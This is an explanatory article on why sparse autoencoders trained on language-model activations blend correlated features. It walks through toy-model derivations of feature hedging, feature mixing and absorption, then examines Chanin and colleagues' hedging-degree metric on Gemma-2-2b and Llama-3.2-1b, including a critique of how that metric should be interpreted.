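# Feature hedging and feature mixing in sparse autoencoders with too few latents or the wrong sparsity

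## Sparse autoencoders and the two sizes their designers must choose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate concepts. Its hidden units are called latents. Ideally, each latent represents one concept and is active when the concept is present in the text and zero otherwise. Researchers inspect and label the latents, then use them to detect a concept or push the model towards it.

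These labels can mislead. Suppose a researcher labels a latent "French poetry" because it becomes active on French poetry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that such a latent may also carry a negative amount of "Harry Potter", only because the two seldom appear together. Adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to get more French poetry would then also subtract Harry Potter, and the negative of a concept may not itself be a concept. *Sparse but Wrong* traces this fault to the designer's choice of how many latents should be active at once, on average. An earlier paper, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), traces a closely related fault to the designer's choice of how many latents the SAE has in total.

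### Features as directions

At every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The working assumption behind SAEs, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the sum at the token "Canada" might include "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature is a concept that the model represents as a direction.

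Most single neurons do not correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. A space has at most as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, some directions must overlap once features outnumber dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions. If the three directions are spread evenly around a circle, they are 120 degrees apart, and a reading along the "green" direction when only "red" is present gives −0.5 times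 the strength of red instead of zero.

This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, because the errors stay small and rarely add up. Having few active features also makes it possible to undo superposition, since there is some hope of identifying the directions in an activation if it is a sum of only a few from a long list. Some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, such as a circle, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave those aside.

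### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes an activation a, which has D numbers, and computes from it a vector f of L numbers, one per latent. From f it computes â, a rebuilt version of a:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It starts by subtracting the decoder bias b_dec, which recentres the activations around their average. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one latent's encoder direction, and its dot product with the centred activation measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. The encoder bias b_enc then shifts each result up or down, which makes the latent easier or harder to activate. Finally, the function σ sets most of the results to zero. A latent is active, or "fires", when its value is above zero.

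The second line, the decoder, reconstructs the input from f. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. The SAE multiplies each active latent's decoder direction by the latent's value in f, sums the results, and adds b_dec back. For "Canada", a perfect SAE would activate one latent for each feature in the sum, with a decoder direction equal to that feature's direction, and leave all other latents at zero. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, except in a "tied" SAE, where the designer forces them to be the same.

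Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss as small as possible. In its general form the loss is

‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Its average over the training data is the reconstruction loss, or mean squared error (MSE). The second term penalises too much activity in f, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term, which some designs omit, revives "dead" latents that have stopped firing. No term measures whether the latents match the features, so they will match only if that gives the lowest loss, which it does not in cases of feature hedging and feature mixing.

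### Width and L0

Width is the number of latents, L. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used up to 16 million on GPT-4. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but Chanin and colleagues think it almost certain that SAEs for language models have fewer latents than the model has features.

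L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50, about 0.15 per cent of the latents fire on a typical token. Raising L0 makes reconstruction easier but each decomposition longer, and most of the literature treats the choice as a trade-off with no correct answer. How designers set L0 depends on the type of SAE.

**L1 SAEs.** Bricken and colleagues use the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalise the L1 norm, the sum of all the latents' values. The designer controls L0 only indirectly, by choosing λ, training the SAE and measuring the L0 that results. Because the penalty grows with a latent's value, it also makes the values of active latents too small. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and exactly matches a feature, and the feature has strength 1 on some input. If the latent's value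 is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, below the true strength. The designer must also hold the decoder directions to a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, without making the code any sparser.

**TopK SAEs.** Gao and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty. Their σ keeps the k largest values on each input and sets all others to zero, so the designer fixes L0 directly by choosing k. The drawback is that every input gets k latents, however much or little it contains.

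**BatchTopK SAEs.** In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the same rule to a whole batch of n inputs and keep the n × k largest values. With 4,096 inputs and k = 32, the SAE keeps 131,072 values, and some inputs can have many more of them than others. The average per input is still k, which no longer has to be a whole number. Outside training there may be no batch to compare with, so Bussmann and colleagues estimate one threshold for all latents and set every value below it to zero. The threshold is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

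*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces **JumpReLU SAEs**, which learn a separate threshold for each latent during training. Values above the threshold stay the same and values below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.8 stays at 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0. The penalty counts the active latents regardless of how large their values are, which avoids the shrinkage caused by L1. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method uses an approximate slope in a narrow window around each threshold. L0 again depends on λ, and reaching a particular L0 can take several training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a later method from Anthropic that replaces the count with a smooth penalty.

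### How features occur together

Whether an SAE blends two features depends largely on how often they are active together. This is a separate matter from the angle between their directions. Two features can stand at right angles and still appear together constantly, as "rain" and "umbrella" might. For features A and B, with P(B | A) for the probability that B is active when A is, there are four cases:

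| Relation | Condition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | P(B \| A) = P(B \| not A) | A text mentions a Tuesday (A); it mentions a left-handed person (B) |
| Positively correlated | P(B \| A) > P(B \| not A) | Rain (A); umbrellas (B) |
| Anti-correlated | P(B \| A) < P(B \| not A) | French poetry (A); Harry Potter (B) |
| Hierarchical | P(B \| not A) = 0 | Dog, the parent (A); poodle, the child (B) |

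Hierarchy is the extreme form of positive correlation, in which the child feature never appears without the parent feature. Exact independence is probably rare in language, and anti-correlation must be widespread, because a token that stands for a dog does not also stand for a cat, a bird or a fish.

Hierarchies of features cause a third fault, feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified it before the other two faults were identified. Suppose a latent seems to track cities in the USA. It fires on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, where a latent for the particular city fires instead. The activation at "Detroit" contains both the general feature and the specific one, and ideally a separate latent would represent each. But if the decoder direction of the Detroit latent already contains "city in the USA", that latent alone can rebuild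 the activation just as accurately. Training for sparsity favours using the single latent. The general latent then has a good decoder direction, but its encoder misses some of the cities it should detect.

Absorption requires the parent and child features to each have a latent, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets wider. Hedging, the fault that *Feature Hedging* describes, occurs only when one of the two features has no latent. Narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption makes hedging worse.

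### Toy models and probes

The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against them. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features, which makes the check possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso specify feature directions at right angles to each other, the probability that each feature is active, and the correlations between features. For each synthetic activation, they randomly draw which features are active, using those probabilities and correlations. Each active feature i gets a strength mᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and the activation is the sum Σ mᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the feature's direction. The SAE trains on millions of these sums without any information about the features or strengths that produced them.

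Afterwards the experimenter can compare every latent with every true feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A clean "French poetry" latent has a cosine of 1 with its own feature and 0 with "Harry Potter", while a blended one has a negative cosine with "Harry Potter".

The experimenter also knows the true L0, the average number of features active on an input. It is the sum of the features' activation probabilities, even when the features are correlated, so five features that are each active 40 per cent of the time give a true L0 of 2. She can also build a ground-truth SAE by hand, with one latent per feature, the true directions in both encoder and decoder, and all biases at zero, and compare its loss with that of a trained SAE. This comparison is the most useful thing a toy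 model offers, because if the trained SAE has blended latents and a lower loss, the loss itself favours the wrong answer and bad luck in training cannot be the explanation.

Toy features at right angles are easier to recover than the overlapping features in a language model. If a sparse autoencoder fails on the toy features, that is fairly strong evidence that it will also have trouble with a language model, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will work on one.

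For language models, researchers rely on indirect tests, and the most relevant one here is sparse probing. The tester takes a concept that people have labelled in a set of texts and picks the k latents that together best predict the label, for example by training a classifier on all latents with an L1 penalty and keeping the k with the largest weights. She then trains a new linear classifier on only those k. A single latent is enough for a good score if it tracks the concept cleanly, but the score drops if the SAE has spread the concept over many latents or blended it with others. The test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have, as Gao and colleagues concede for their own single-latent version.

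### Too few latents, or the wrong number at once

Feature hedging is caused by a dictionary that is too narrow. For example, if "French poetry" has a latent and "Harry Potter" has none, the French poetry latent picks up a negative component of Harry Potter because that lowers the reconstruction loss. Feature mixing can happen even when the dictionary is wide enough to give every feature its own latent. If L0 is wrong, the French poetry and Harry Potter latents still blend. When L0 is too low, this happens because too few latents may fire, and a blended latent can then reconstruct more of an activation than a clean one.

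Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a version of hedging, and the two are similar because in both the SAE makes up for a shortage by exploiting correlations. They need different remedies, though, because adding latents does not correct a wrong L0, and a feature that lacks a latent will still lack one after L0 is changed. The designer also cannot choose the width and L0 separately, because the right L0 depends on the width. A dictionary that covers only half of the features should have fewer latents active on each input than one that covers them all.

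## Too few latents: how one latent comes to mix two features

Feature hedging can occur even in a dictionary with a single latent, and in *Feature Hedging* Chanin and colleagues use this case to show why the reconstruction loss favours it. A latent that reconstructs two correlated features imperfectly can have a lower squared error than one that reconstructs the first perfectly and ignores the second. The latent includes the second feature with a positive sign if the two tend to appear together and a negative sign if they tend not to.

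### One latent and two features

The toy model has two features, f₁ and f₂, with random directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. (A numbered f stands for a feature here, not for the value of a latent.) Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, so an activation is always zero, f₁, f₂ or f₁ + f₂. In every experiment, f₁ is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and only the behaviour of f₂ changes. Ideally, the single latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂, and the decoder bias would stay at zero, because the activations have no added constant.

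| Relation | P(f₂ \| f₁) | P(f₂ \| not f₁) | P(f₂) | What the latent learns | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ alone | Not needed |
| Hierarchical (f₁ is the parent) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | f₁ plus some f₂ | None |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | f₁ plus some f₂ | Removes the f₂ if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.175 | f₁ minus some f₂ | None |

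When the features are independent, the latent contains no f₂, but the decoder bias points along f₂ with length 0.2, the probability that f₂ is active. The SAE adds this bias to every reconstruction, so each one contains a fifth of f₂ whether or not f₂ is in the input.

In the hierarchical case, the latent itself mixes the two features. Its cosine with f₂ is about a quarter of its cosine with f₁, in both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the L1 penalty does not help, because the penalty can discourage mixing only when mixing makes the latent more active. Here f₂ appears only on inputs where f₁ already makes the latent fire, so adding some f₂ to the encoder direction never makes the latent fire on an additional input.

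The positively correlated pair is different because f₂ also appears without f₁, on 7.5 per cent of inputs (0.75 × 0.1). A latent with some f₂ in its encoder direction can fire on those inputs too. These firings are false positives for anyone using the latent to detect f₁. They also raise L0, so a strong enough sparsity penalty can outweigh the benefit of mixing in f₂. Chanin and colleagues found hedging with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but none with a coefficient of 0.1.

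For the anti-correlated pair, the f₂ component is negative. It lowers the latent's value when f₂ is present, so it can never cause an extra firing, and the L1 penalty again has no effect on the blend. Anti-correlation must be common in language, which limits the penalty's usefulness as a remedy. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs do not have an L1 penalty.

### The same features with two latents

These experiments combine a correlation with a missing latent, and either could cause the mixing. To separate them, Chanin and colleagues trained one two-latent SAE on the positively correlated pair and another on the anti-correlated pair. For the positively correlated pair, they kept the L1 coefficient at 0.001, the value at which the single latent had hedged. Both SAEs recovered both features perfectly. So correlation alone does not cause mixing, at least for features at right angles and with these probabilities,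 and adding a latent removes the mixing without any change to the penalty.

The control does not cover the hierarchical pair. There a second latent removes hedging but brings in feature absorption.

### Why the blend has a lower squared error

The hierarchical pair is the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose the latent has the value 1 whenever f₁ is active and 0 otherwise, and let w be the amount of f₂ in its decoder direction. On 80 per cent of the inputs where the latent fires, f₁ is alone. The reconstruction then contains an amount w of f₂ that should not be there, and the squared error is w². On the other 20 per cent, f₂ is present at strength 1 and the squared error is (1 − w)². The average over inputs with f₁ is

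0.8w² + 0.2(1 − w)²

For a clean latent, w is 0 and the average is 0.2. The average is lowest at w = 0.2, where it is 0.16. The blended latent has the lower average even though it is wrong every time it fires and the clean one is wrong only one time in five, because squaring makes one large error add more to the average than several small ones.

This result depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the plain distance between the activation and its reconstruction, the average would be 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.6w, and the clean latent would have the lowest loss. If f₂ accompanied f₁ more than half the time, even this loss would be lowest for a latent that contained all of f₂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that a low L0 also lets an SAE reduce its squared error by mixing correlated features.

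*Feature Hedging* gives no formula for the size of the blend, but the same reasoning supplies one for all four cases. Keep the assumption that the latent is an on/off gate for f₁, and allow a decoder bias b. The SAE then has only two possible outputs: b when f₁ is absent, and b + d when f₁ is present, where d is the latent's decoder direction. The squared error is lowest when each output equals the average of the activations it has to reconstruct:

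b = P(f₂ | not f₁) f₂

b + d = f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) f₂

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] f₂

The latent thus contains f₂ in proportion to how much more often f₂ is active with f₁ than without it. The next table shows what the formula gives for the four experiments and compares the resulting error with that of a clean latent, which has d = f₁ and its best possible bias.

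| Relation | f₂ in the decoder direction | f₂ in the decoder bias | MSE with a clean latent | MSE with the best gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0400 |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1094 | 0.1075 |
| Anti-correlated | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1444 | 0.1425 |

The formula gives the same signs as the trained latents in the three cases where hedging appeared. For independent features, it also gives the clean latent and the bias of 0.2.

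The formula does not explain why a strong L1 penalty removed f₂ from the decoder direction in the positively correlated pair. It predicts that the decoder should have kept about 0.1 of f₂, but Chanin and colleagues report none. The rise in L0 helps explain why the encoder would ignore f₂. But the penalty acts on the latent's value, so a latent that fires only on f₁ can still have f₂ in its decoder direction without increasing the penalty. Their result comes from one pair of features and two values of the coefficient, so it would be unwise to rely on a strong L1 penalty to remove mixing from decoder directions in general.

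### What the decoder bias does

Without a decoder bias, b would be zero and the formula would become d = f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) f₂. The latent would then contain 0.2 of f₂ even when the features are independent. The bias prevents this by supplying the amount of f₂ that is present on average anyway, so the latent adds only the difference that f₁ makes.

Chanin and colleagues liken the bias to a latent for a feature that is always on. Every other feature is then a child of this feature, because none can be active without it, and the bias hedges just as the parent's latent does in the hierarchical case. In their experiments, the bias consistently picked up positive components of the features that had no latent. It held only the average of what the latent had left out, rather than the average of the whole activation, since it contained none of f₁ even though f₁ is active more often than f₂.

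### How large the blend can be

The gate formula gives positive and negative hedging very different limits. If f₂ nearly always accompanies f₁ and is otherwise rare, the positive component approaches 1. The negative component can never be larger in magnitude than P(f₂ | not f₁), which is usually small if, as is probably the case, most features of a language model are rare. For example, if "Harry Potter" is active on one token in 10,000 and has no latent, a latent that fires only on French poetry would have a negative "Harry Potter" component with a magnitude of at most about 0.0001. A large negative component between two rare features would need some other cause.

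Small components can still add up if the missing features are at right angles to each other, because each contributes its own term to d. A thousand missing features with a difference of 0.01 each would together have a length of about 0.32, which would lower the latent's cosine with its own feature from 1 to about 0.95. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in a language model's SAE to appear as this kind of noise in every latent, making latents worse at both detection and steering.

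The blended latent is a reasonable summary of the data, but it misdescribes what the model represents. In the hierarchical example, activations that contain f₁ cluster around an average of f₁ + 0.2f₂, and the latent's decoder direction points at that average. The 0.2 depends on how often the child feature appears alongside the parent in the SAE's training texts. If the child feature appeared with the parent twice as often, the latent's direction would change even though the model and its features had stayed the same. Steering with the latent also adds f₂ on every input, including those where f₂ doesn't belong.

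### A latent whose value can vary

The gate formula gives a component of 0.2 for the hierarchical pair, less than the 0.25 that Chanin and colleagues observed. The gap comes from the assumption that the latent is either on or off. Once the encoder direction includes some f₂, the latent fires more strongly on f₁ + f₂ than on f₁ alone, and this difference in activation lets it reconstruct both inputs better.

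A tied latent without biases is the simplest version. Let u be its direction, of length 1. On an activation a, its value is the dot product u·a and the reconstruction is (u·a)u. (ReLU changes nothing here, because u·a is never negative if u has no negative components.) By Pythagoras, the squared error is

‖a‖² − (u·a)²

The first term does not depend on u, so the best direction is the one that makes the average of (u·a)² as large as possible. That average equals uᵀMu, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of aaᵀ. Measured along f₁ and f₂, M has P(f₁) and P(f₂) on its diagonal and the probability that both are active in the other two places:

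M = [[0.25, 0.05], [0.05, 0.05]]

The best u is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction that multiplication by M stretches the most without turning it. For a vector with r parts of f₂ to one part of f₁, the eigenvector condition reduces to

0.05r² + 0.2r − 0.05 = 0

The positive solution is r = √5 − 2, or about 0.236, which is close to the observed ratio of one quarter. At this ratio the error is 0.038, compared with 0.05 for a clean latent. With a decoder bias, the line of reconstructions no longer has to pass through zero, and the ratio changes only slightly, to 0.251.

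This calculation also explains why hedging affects the encoder and the decoder equally. For any decoder direction of length 1, the latent value that minimizes reconstruction error is the activation's dot product with that direction. So if the decoder direction includes some of f₂, the best encoder direction includes f₂ in the same proportion, even if the two don't share weights.

### The loss curves

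To test whether reconstruction loss is the cause, Chanin and colleagues calculated the expected loss of a tied latent for a whole range of directions between f₁ and f₂:

l = αf₂ + (1 − α)f₁, rescaled to length 1

The latent is f₁ at α = 0, an equal blend of f₁ and f₂ at α = 0.5, and f₂ at α = 1. The features are again parent and child, so f₂ is active only when f₁ is. In one version, f₁ is active alone on 30 per cent of inputs and both features are active on 10 per cent. In the other, f₁ is active alone on 10 per cent and both are active on 30 per cent. In both versions, the loss has a single minimum between f₁ and the equal blend.

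The eigenvector method locates the minima. The matrices for the two versions are [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]] and [[0.4, 0.3], [0.3, 0.3]], and the best ratios r of f₂ to f₁ are 0.303 and 0.847. Since α = r/(1 + r), the minima are near α = 0.23 and α = 0.46. Mixing reduces the reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.070 in the first version and from 0.30 to 0.046 in the second. In the second version, f₂ is present three out of four times that a clean f₁ latent fires, and the clean latent would leave it out of the reconstruction.

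Chanin and colleagues drew each curve with an L1 coefficient of 0 and again with 0.1. The penalty moves the minimum by less than 0.002 in α, towards more f₂. The strongest evidence that sparsity does not cause hedging is that hedging occurs even at a coefficient of 0, where there is no sparsity penalty. The single minimum also rules out bad luck in training, because there is no clean solution with a lower loss that the SAE might have missed.

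The clean latent is never optimal for a parent and a child, whatever their probabilities. If the parent appears alone with probability s and with the child with probability c, the ratio r satisfies cr² + sr − c = 0, and r = 0 is a solution only if c is zero. As s shrinks towards zero, r approaches 1. When s is zero, the parent never appears without the child, so an SAE cannot learn from the data that they are two features.

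A theorem about larger dictionaries also involves an eigenvector. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study SAEs trained on the embeddings of models that handle both images and text. Their theorem applies when the latents are tied and have no biases, and there are fewer latents than feature directions. The best dictionary divides the features into groups with one latent each, and each latent's direction is the leading eigenvector of the sum of its group's second-moment matrices.

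Lee and colleagues' result supports the calculation above only by analogy, because they assume that features are independent and so rare that two are almost never active together, and that one latent fires at a time. Correlation therefore plays no part in their result, and features blend only if their directions overlap. For two features at right angles, the eigenvector is just the stronger one. The toy model of hedging leaves out the effect of overlap, but their theorem suggests that a narrow dictionary can blend even completely uncorrelated features if they point in similar directions.

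### Hedging compared with absorption

The hierarchical pair allows a direct comparison of hedging and absorption, because Chanin and colleagues used features with the same probabilities in *A is for Absorption*. There too, the parent is active on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, always together with the parent, at strength 1 and in 50 dimensions. The toy model has two more features, which are independent, and the SAE has four latents, enough for every feature. The parent latent's decoder direction contains only the parent feature, but its encoder direction contains a negative amount of the child feature, which keeps the latent from firing when the child is present. The child latent's decoder direction is the sum of both features.

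Their proof shows why the cause must be sparsity. Call the parent f₁ and the child f₂, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On the input f₁ + f₂, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for any δ. The autoencoder also reconstructs the input f₁ perfectly, so reconstruction loss is zero at every degree of absorption. But the latent values on f₁ + f₂ sum to 2 − δ. With the probabilities above, the average L1 norm falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, so even a small L1 penalty favours absorption. In hedging, mixing the features lowers the reconstruction loss itself, so it happens even without a penalty.

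Hedging also differs from absorption in that it can arise from any correlation between features, positive or negative. Absorption requires a hierarchy, although a near-hierarchy is enough for a weak form of it. In another toy model in *A is for Absorption*, the child feature appears with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. The parent's latent has a value of 1.00 when the parent is alone and 0.67 when the child is also present, so it still fires when both are present, but too weakly.

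Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder, but not the parent's decoder. In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the word "short" has absorbed "starts with S". Its decoder contains about a fifth as much of that direction as the main "starts with S" latent's decoder does, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

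Hedging, by contrast, changes a latent's encoder and decoder by about the same amount, so a remedy for absorption that relies on the two changing unevenly does not help against hedging. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder to the decoder removes absorption in toy models, but the latent in the hedging loss curves already has a tied encoder and decoder.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones, make it possible to offset one with the other. The two faults are easier to tell apart in the parent's decoder. When the child gets its own latent, absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged, whereas a parent latent that had been hedging loses the child's component from its decoder. Chanin and colleagues use this change to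 look for hedging in language models.

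## Measuring hedging in dictionaries trained on language models

Because a language model's true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues look for hedging by adding latents to a trained dictionary and checking how the old latents change. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, and a new latent then represents that feature, keeping the part in the old latent no longer lowers the reconstruction loss. Training should remove it, which moves the old latent's decoder direction along the direction of the new latent. In a dictionary without hedging, adding a latent should leave the old ones unchanged.

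Chanin and colleagues examine the decoder because adding a latent for a child feature can also cause absorption, which would shift the old latent's encoder in the same direction as removing a blend would. Absorption does not change the old latent's decoder direction, so they conclude that any change in that direction must come from hedging. The toy models support ruling out absorption, but old decoder directions can also change for other reasons.

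### How to calculate hedging degree

Chanin and colleagues call their measure hedging degree, h. The calculation has six steps:

1. Train an SAE with L latents.
2. Copy it and add N new latents to the copy. Chanin and colleagues use N = 64.
3. Continue training both the original and the widened copy on the same tokens, so that the effects of further training are not mistaken for effects of the new latents.
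4. Scale every decoder direction to length 1. For each old latent i, subtract its direction in the original from its direction in the widened copy. The difference is δᵢ.
5. Find the length of the part of δᵢ that lies in the space spanned by the N new decoder directions. Then do the same for N random directions, and subtract the second length from the first.
6. Average the result over the L old latents.

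As a formula,

h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

Here P_new projects a vector onto the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. If these directions are the columns of W, then P_new = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, where the inverse corrects for overlap between them. P_rand does the same for the random directions.

The subtraction is necessary because 64 directions capture part of any movement, whatever its cause. An activation in the middle of Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so a random 64-dimensional subspace captures on average 64/2,304 of a vector's squared length, or about a sixth of its length.

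The hierarchical pair from the toy model illustrates the formula. A tied latent without biases learned about 0.236 parts of the child f₂ to one part of the parent f₁, which is 0.973f₁ + 0.230f₂ after scaling to length 1. Suppose a second latent takes over f₂ and the old latent becomes exactly f₁. The old latent then changes by 0.027f₁ − 0.230f₂, and the projection of this change on the new latent has length 0.230. Its projection on a random direction in 50 dimensions would have length about 0.026. Subtracting this gives an h of about 0.20, close to the amount of f₂ that the old latent lost.

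Absorption can still lower h and make hedging look smaller than it is, even though it does not move the old latent's decoder direction. Under full absorption, the new latent's decoder direction is an equal mix of f₁ and f₂. The old latent loses as much f₂ as before, but the projection of its change on the new latent is only 0.144, so h falls to about 0.12.

### Results for two language models

Chanin and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small open models from Google and Meta. They used 250 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, before widening the SAEs and another 250 million afterward. Most experiments used a layer near the middle of the model.

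Each new latent began as a short random vector, with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. In BatchTopK SAEs, the auxiliary loss kept the new latents from dying. In L1 SAEs with a strong penalty, most new latents died quickly, so Chanin and colleagues lowered the penalty when they added the latents and then gradually raised it again. They set a minimum for the lowered penalty to avoid disturbing the old latents too much.

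| What varied | Range | Effect on hedging degree |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 65,536 latents | Falls steeply as width grows; much higher at 4,096 latents and below; never zero |
| L0 | About 5 to 200 | Somewhat higher at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs; small compared with the effect of width |
| Layer | Early to late | No large effect; the two types of SAE converge towards the end |
| Type of SAE | L1 and BatchTopK | Higher in BatchTopK SAEs |

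Width affects hedging degree in the direction the toy models predict. L0 has only a small effect, but a wrong L0 may still be harmful. Hedging degree measures the difference between the original dictionary and a widened copy. Adding 64 latents to a dictionary of thousands does little to correct a wrong L0, so blends caused by the wrong L0 should remain in both and cancel out.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that L1 SAEs hedge less because the L1 penalty discourages blends of positively correlated features, as it did in one toy experiment. But the two types of SAE were also trained differently. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.0003 for BatchTopK and 0.00007 for L1. BatchTopK's rate, more than four times as high, could make its old latents move further for reasons unrelated to hedging. Hedging degree grows with this movement because it measures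 a length, not a share of the total change. The default L0 was 25 for BatchTopK and around 50 for L1. Attributing the gap to the penalty would require a comparison at the same learning rate and L0.

### A new latent for style sheets

Hedging degree averages over thousands of latents, so Chanin and colleagues also examined the effect of adding just one. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, then continued training it with and without an extra latent. After training, the new latent fired on references to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages.

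They then looked for the old latent whose decoder direction had lost the most along the new latent's direction. It was a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page. Links to style sheets set "rel" to "stylesheet", but links to other kinds of file use the attribute too. Chanin and colleagues therefore see CSS as the child and "rel" as the parent, the kind of pair for which they expect strong hedging.

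The match is unlikely to be chance. If the old latents had moved at random, the one with the largest loss out of 8,192 would probably have had nothing to do with web pages. The evidence for a hierarchy is weaker. In a strict hierarchy, the "rel" feature must be active on every token where the CSS feature is active. Chanin and colleagues infer the relation from the texts on which each latent fires most strongly, but they don't report how often the two fire together. An ordinary positive correlation would fit this evidence equally well.

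A third possibility is that the two features point in similar directions, since both concern HTML. By Lee and colleagues' theorem, that overlap alone might be enough to make a latent blend them. Adding a new latent would separate this blend too, and the old latent would appear to change in much the same way.

### Why the fall with width is hard to interpret

Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents at every width. This enlarges a dictionary of 128 latents by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. The formula averages over all the old latents, so the result can fall as width increases even if the blends stay the same size.

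Suppose each new latent removes a blend from ten old latents. The 64 new latents then affect 640 old ones, which is about 8 per cent of a dictionary with 8,192 latents and 1 per cent of one with 65,536. Hedging degree would be eight times lower in the wider dictionary, even though the affected latents in both were equally blended. Absorption can also lower the measured hedging degree, and it gets worse with width, so it may add to this difference.

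Some of the fall is probably real. A wider dictionary leaves out fewer features, and those it leaves out are likely to be rarer, which usually makes their contribution to a blend smaller. The curve does not show how much of the fall comes from this. Chanin and colleagues could separate the real part from the rest by also reporting the change in the most affected latents at each width.

Hedging degree detects only hedging that involves the features the 64 new latents happen to learn, so it does not estimate all the hedging in a dictionary. If thousands of other features still have no latent, their contributions stay in the old latents and the metric misses them.

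### Whether a positive value must mean hedging

Chanin and colleagues treat any value above zero as hedging beyond what random noise would produce. This assumes that the random directions are a fair comparison. The geometry of the measure gives reason to doubt that, though Chanin and colleagues do not raise this objection and it is not based on an experiment.

The random directions are spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, but language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Since an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, its decoder directions and their changes during training will tend to concentrate where the activations vary most. The old latents' changes can therefore overlap more with the new latents than with random directions, even if the new latents did not cause those changes.

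Suppose, for example, that the new latents and all changes to the old ones lie within the same 400 dimensions but are otherwise random. The 64 new latents would capture about 40 per cent of the length of each change, since √(64/400) = 0.4, while the 64 random directions would capture only about 17 per cent. Hedging degree would then be about 0.23 times the average length of the changes, even though there was no hedging.

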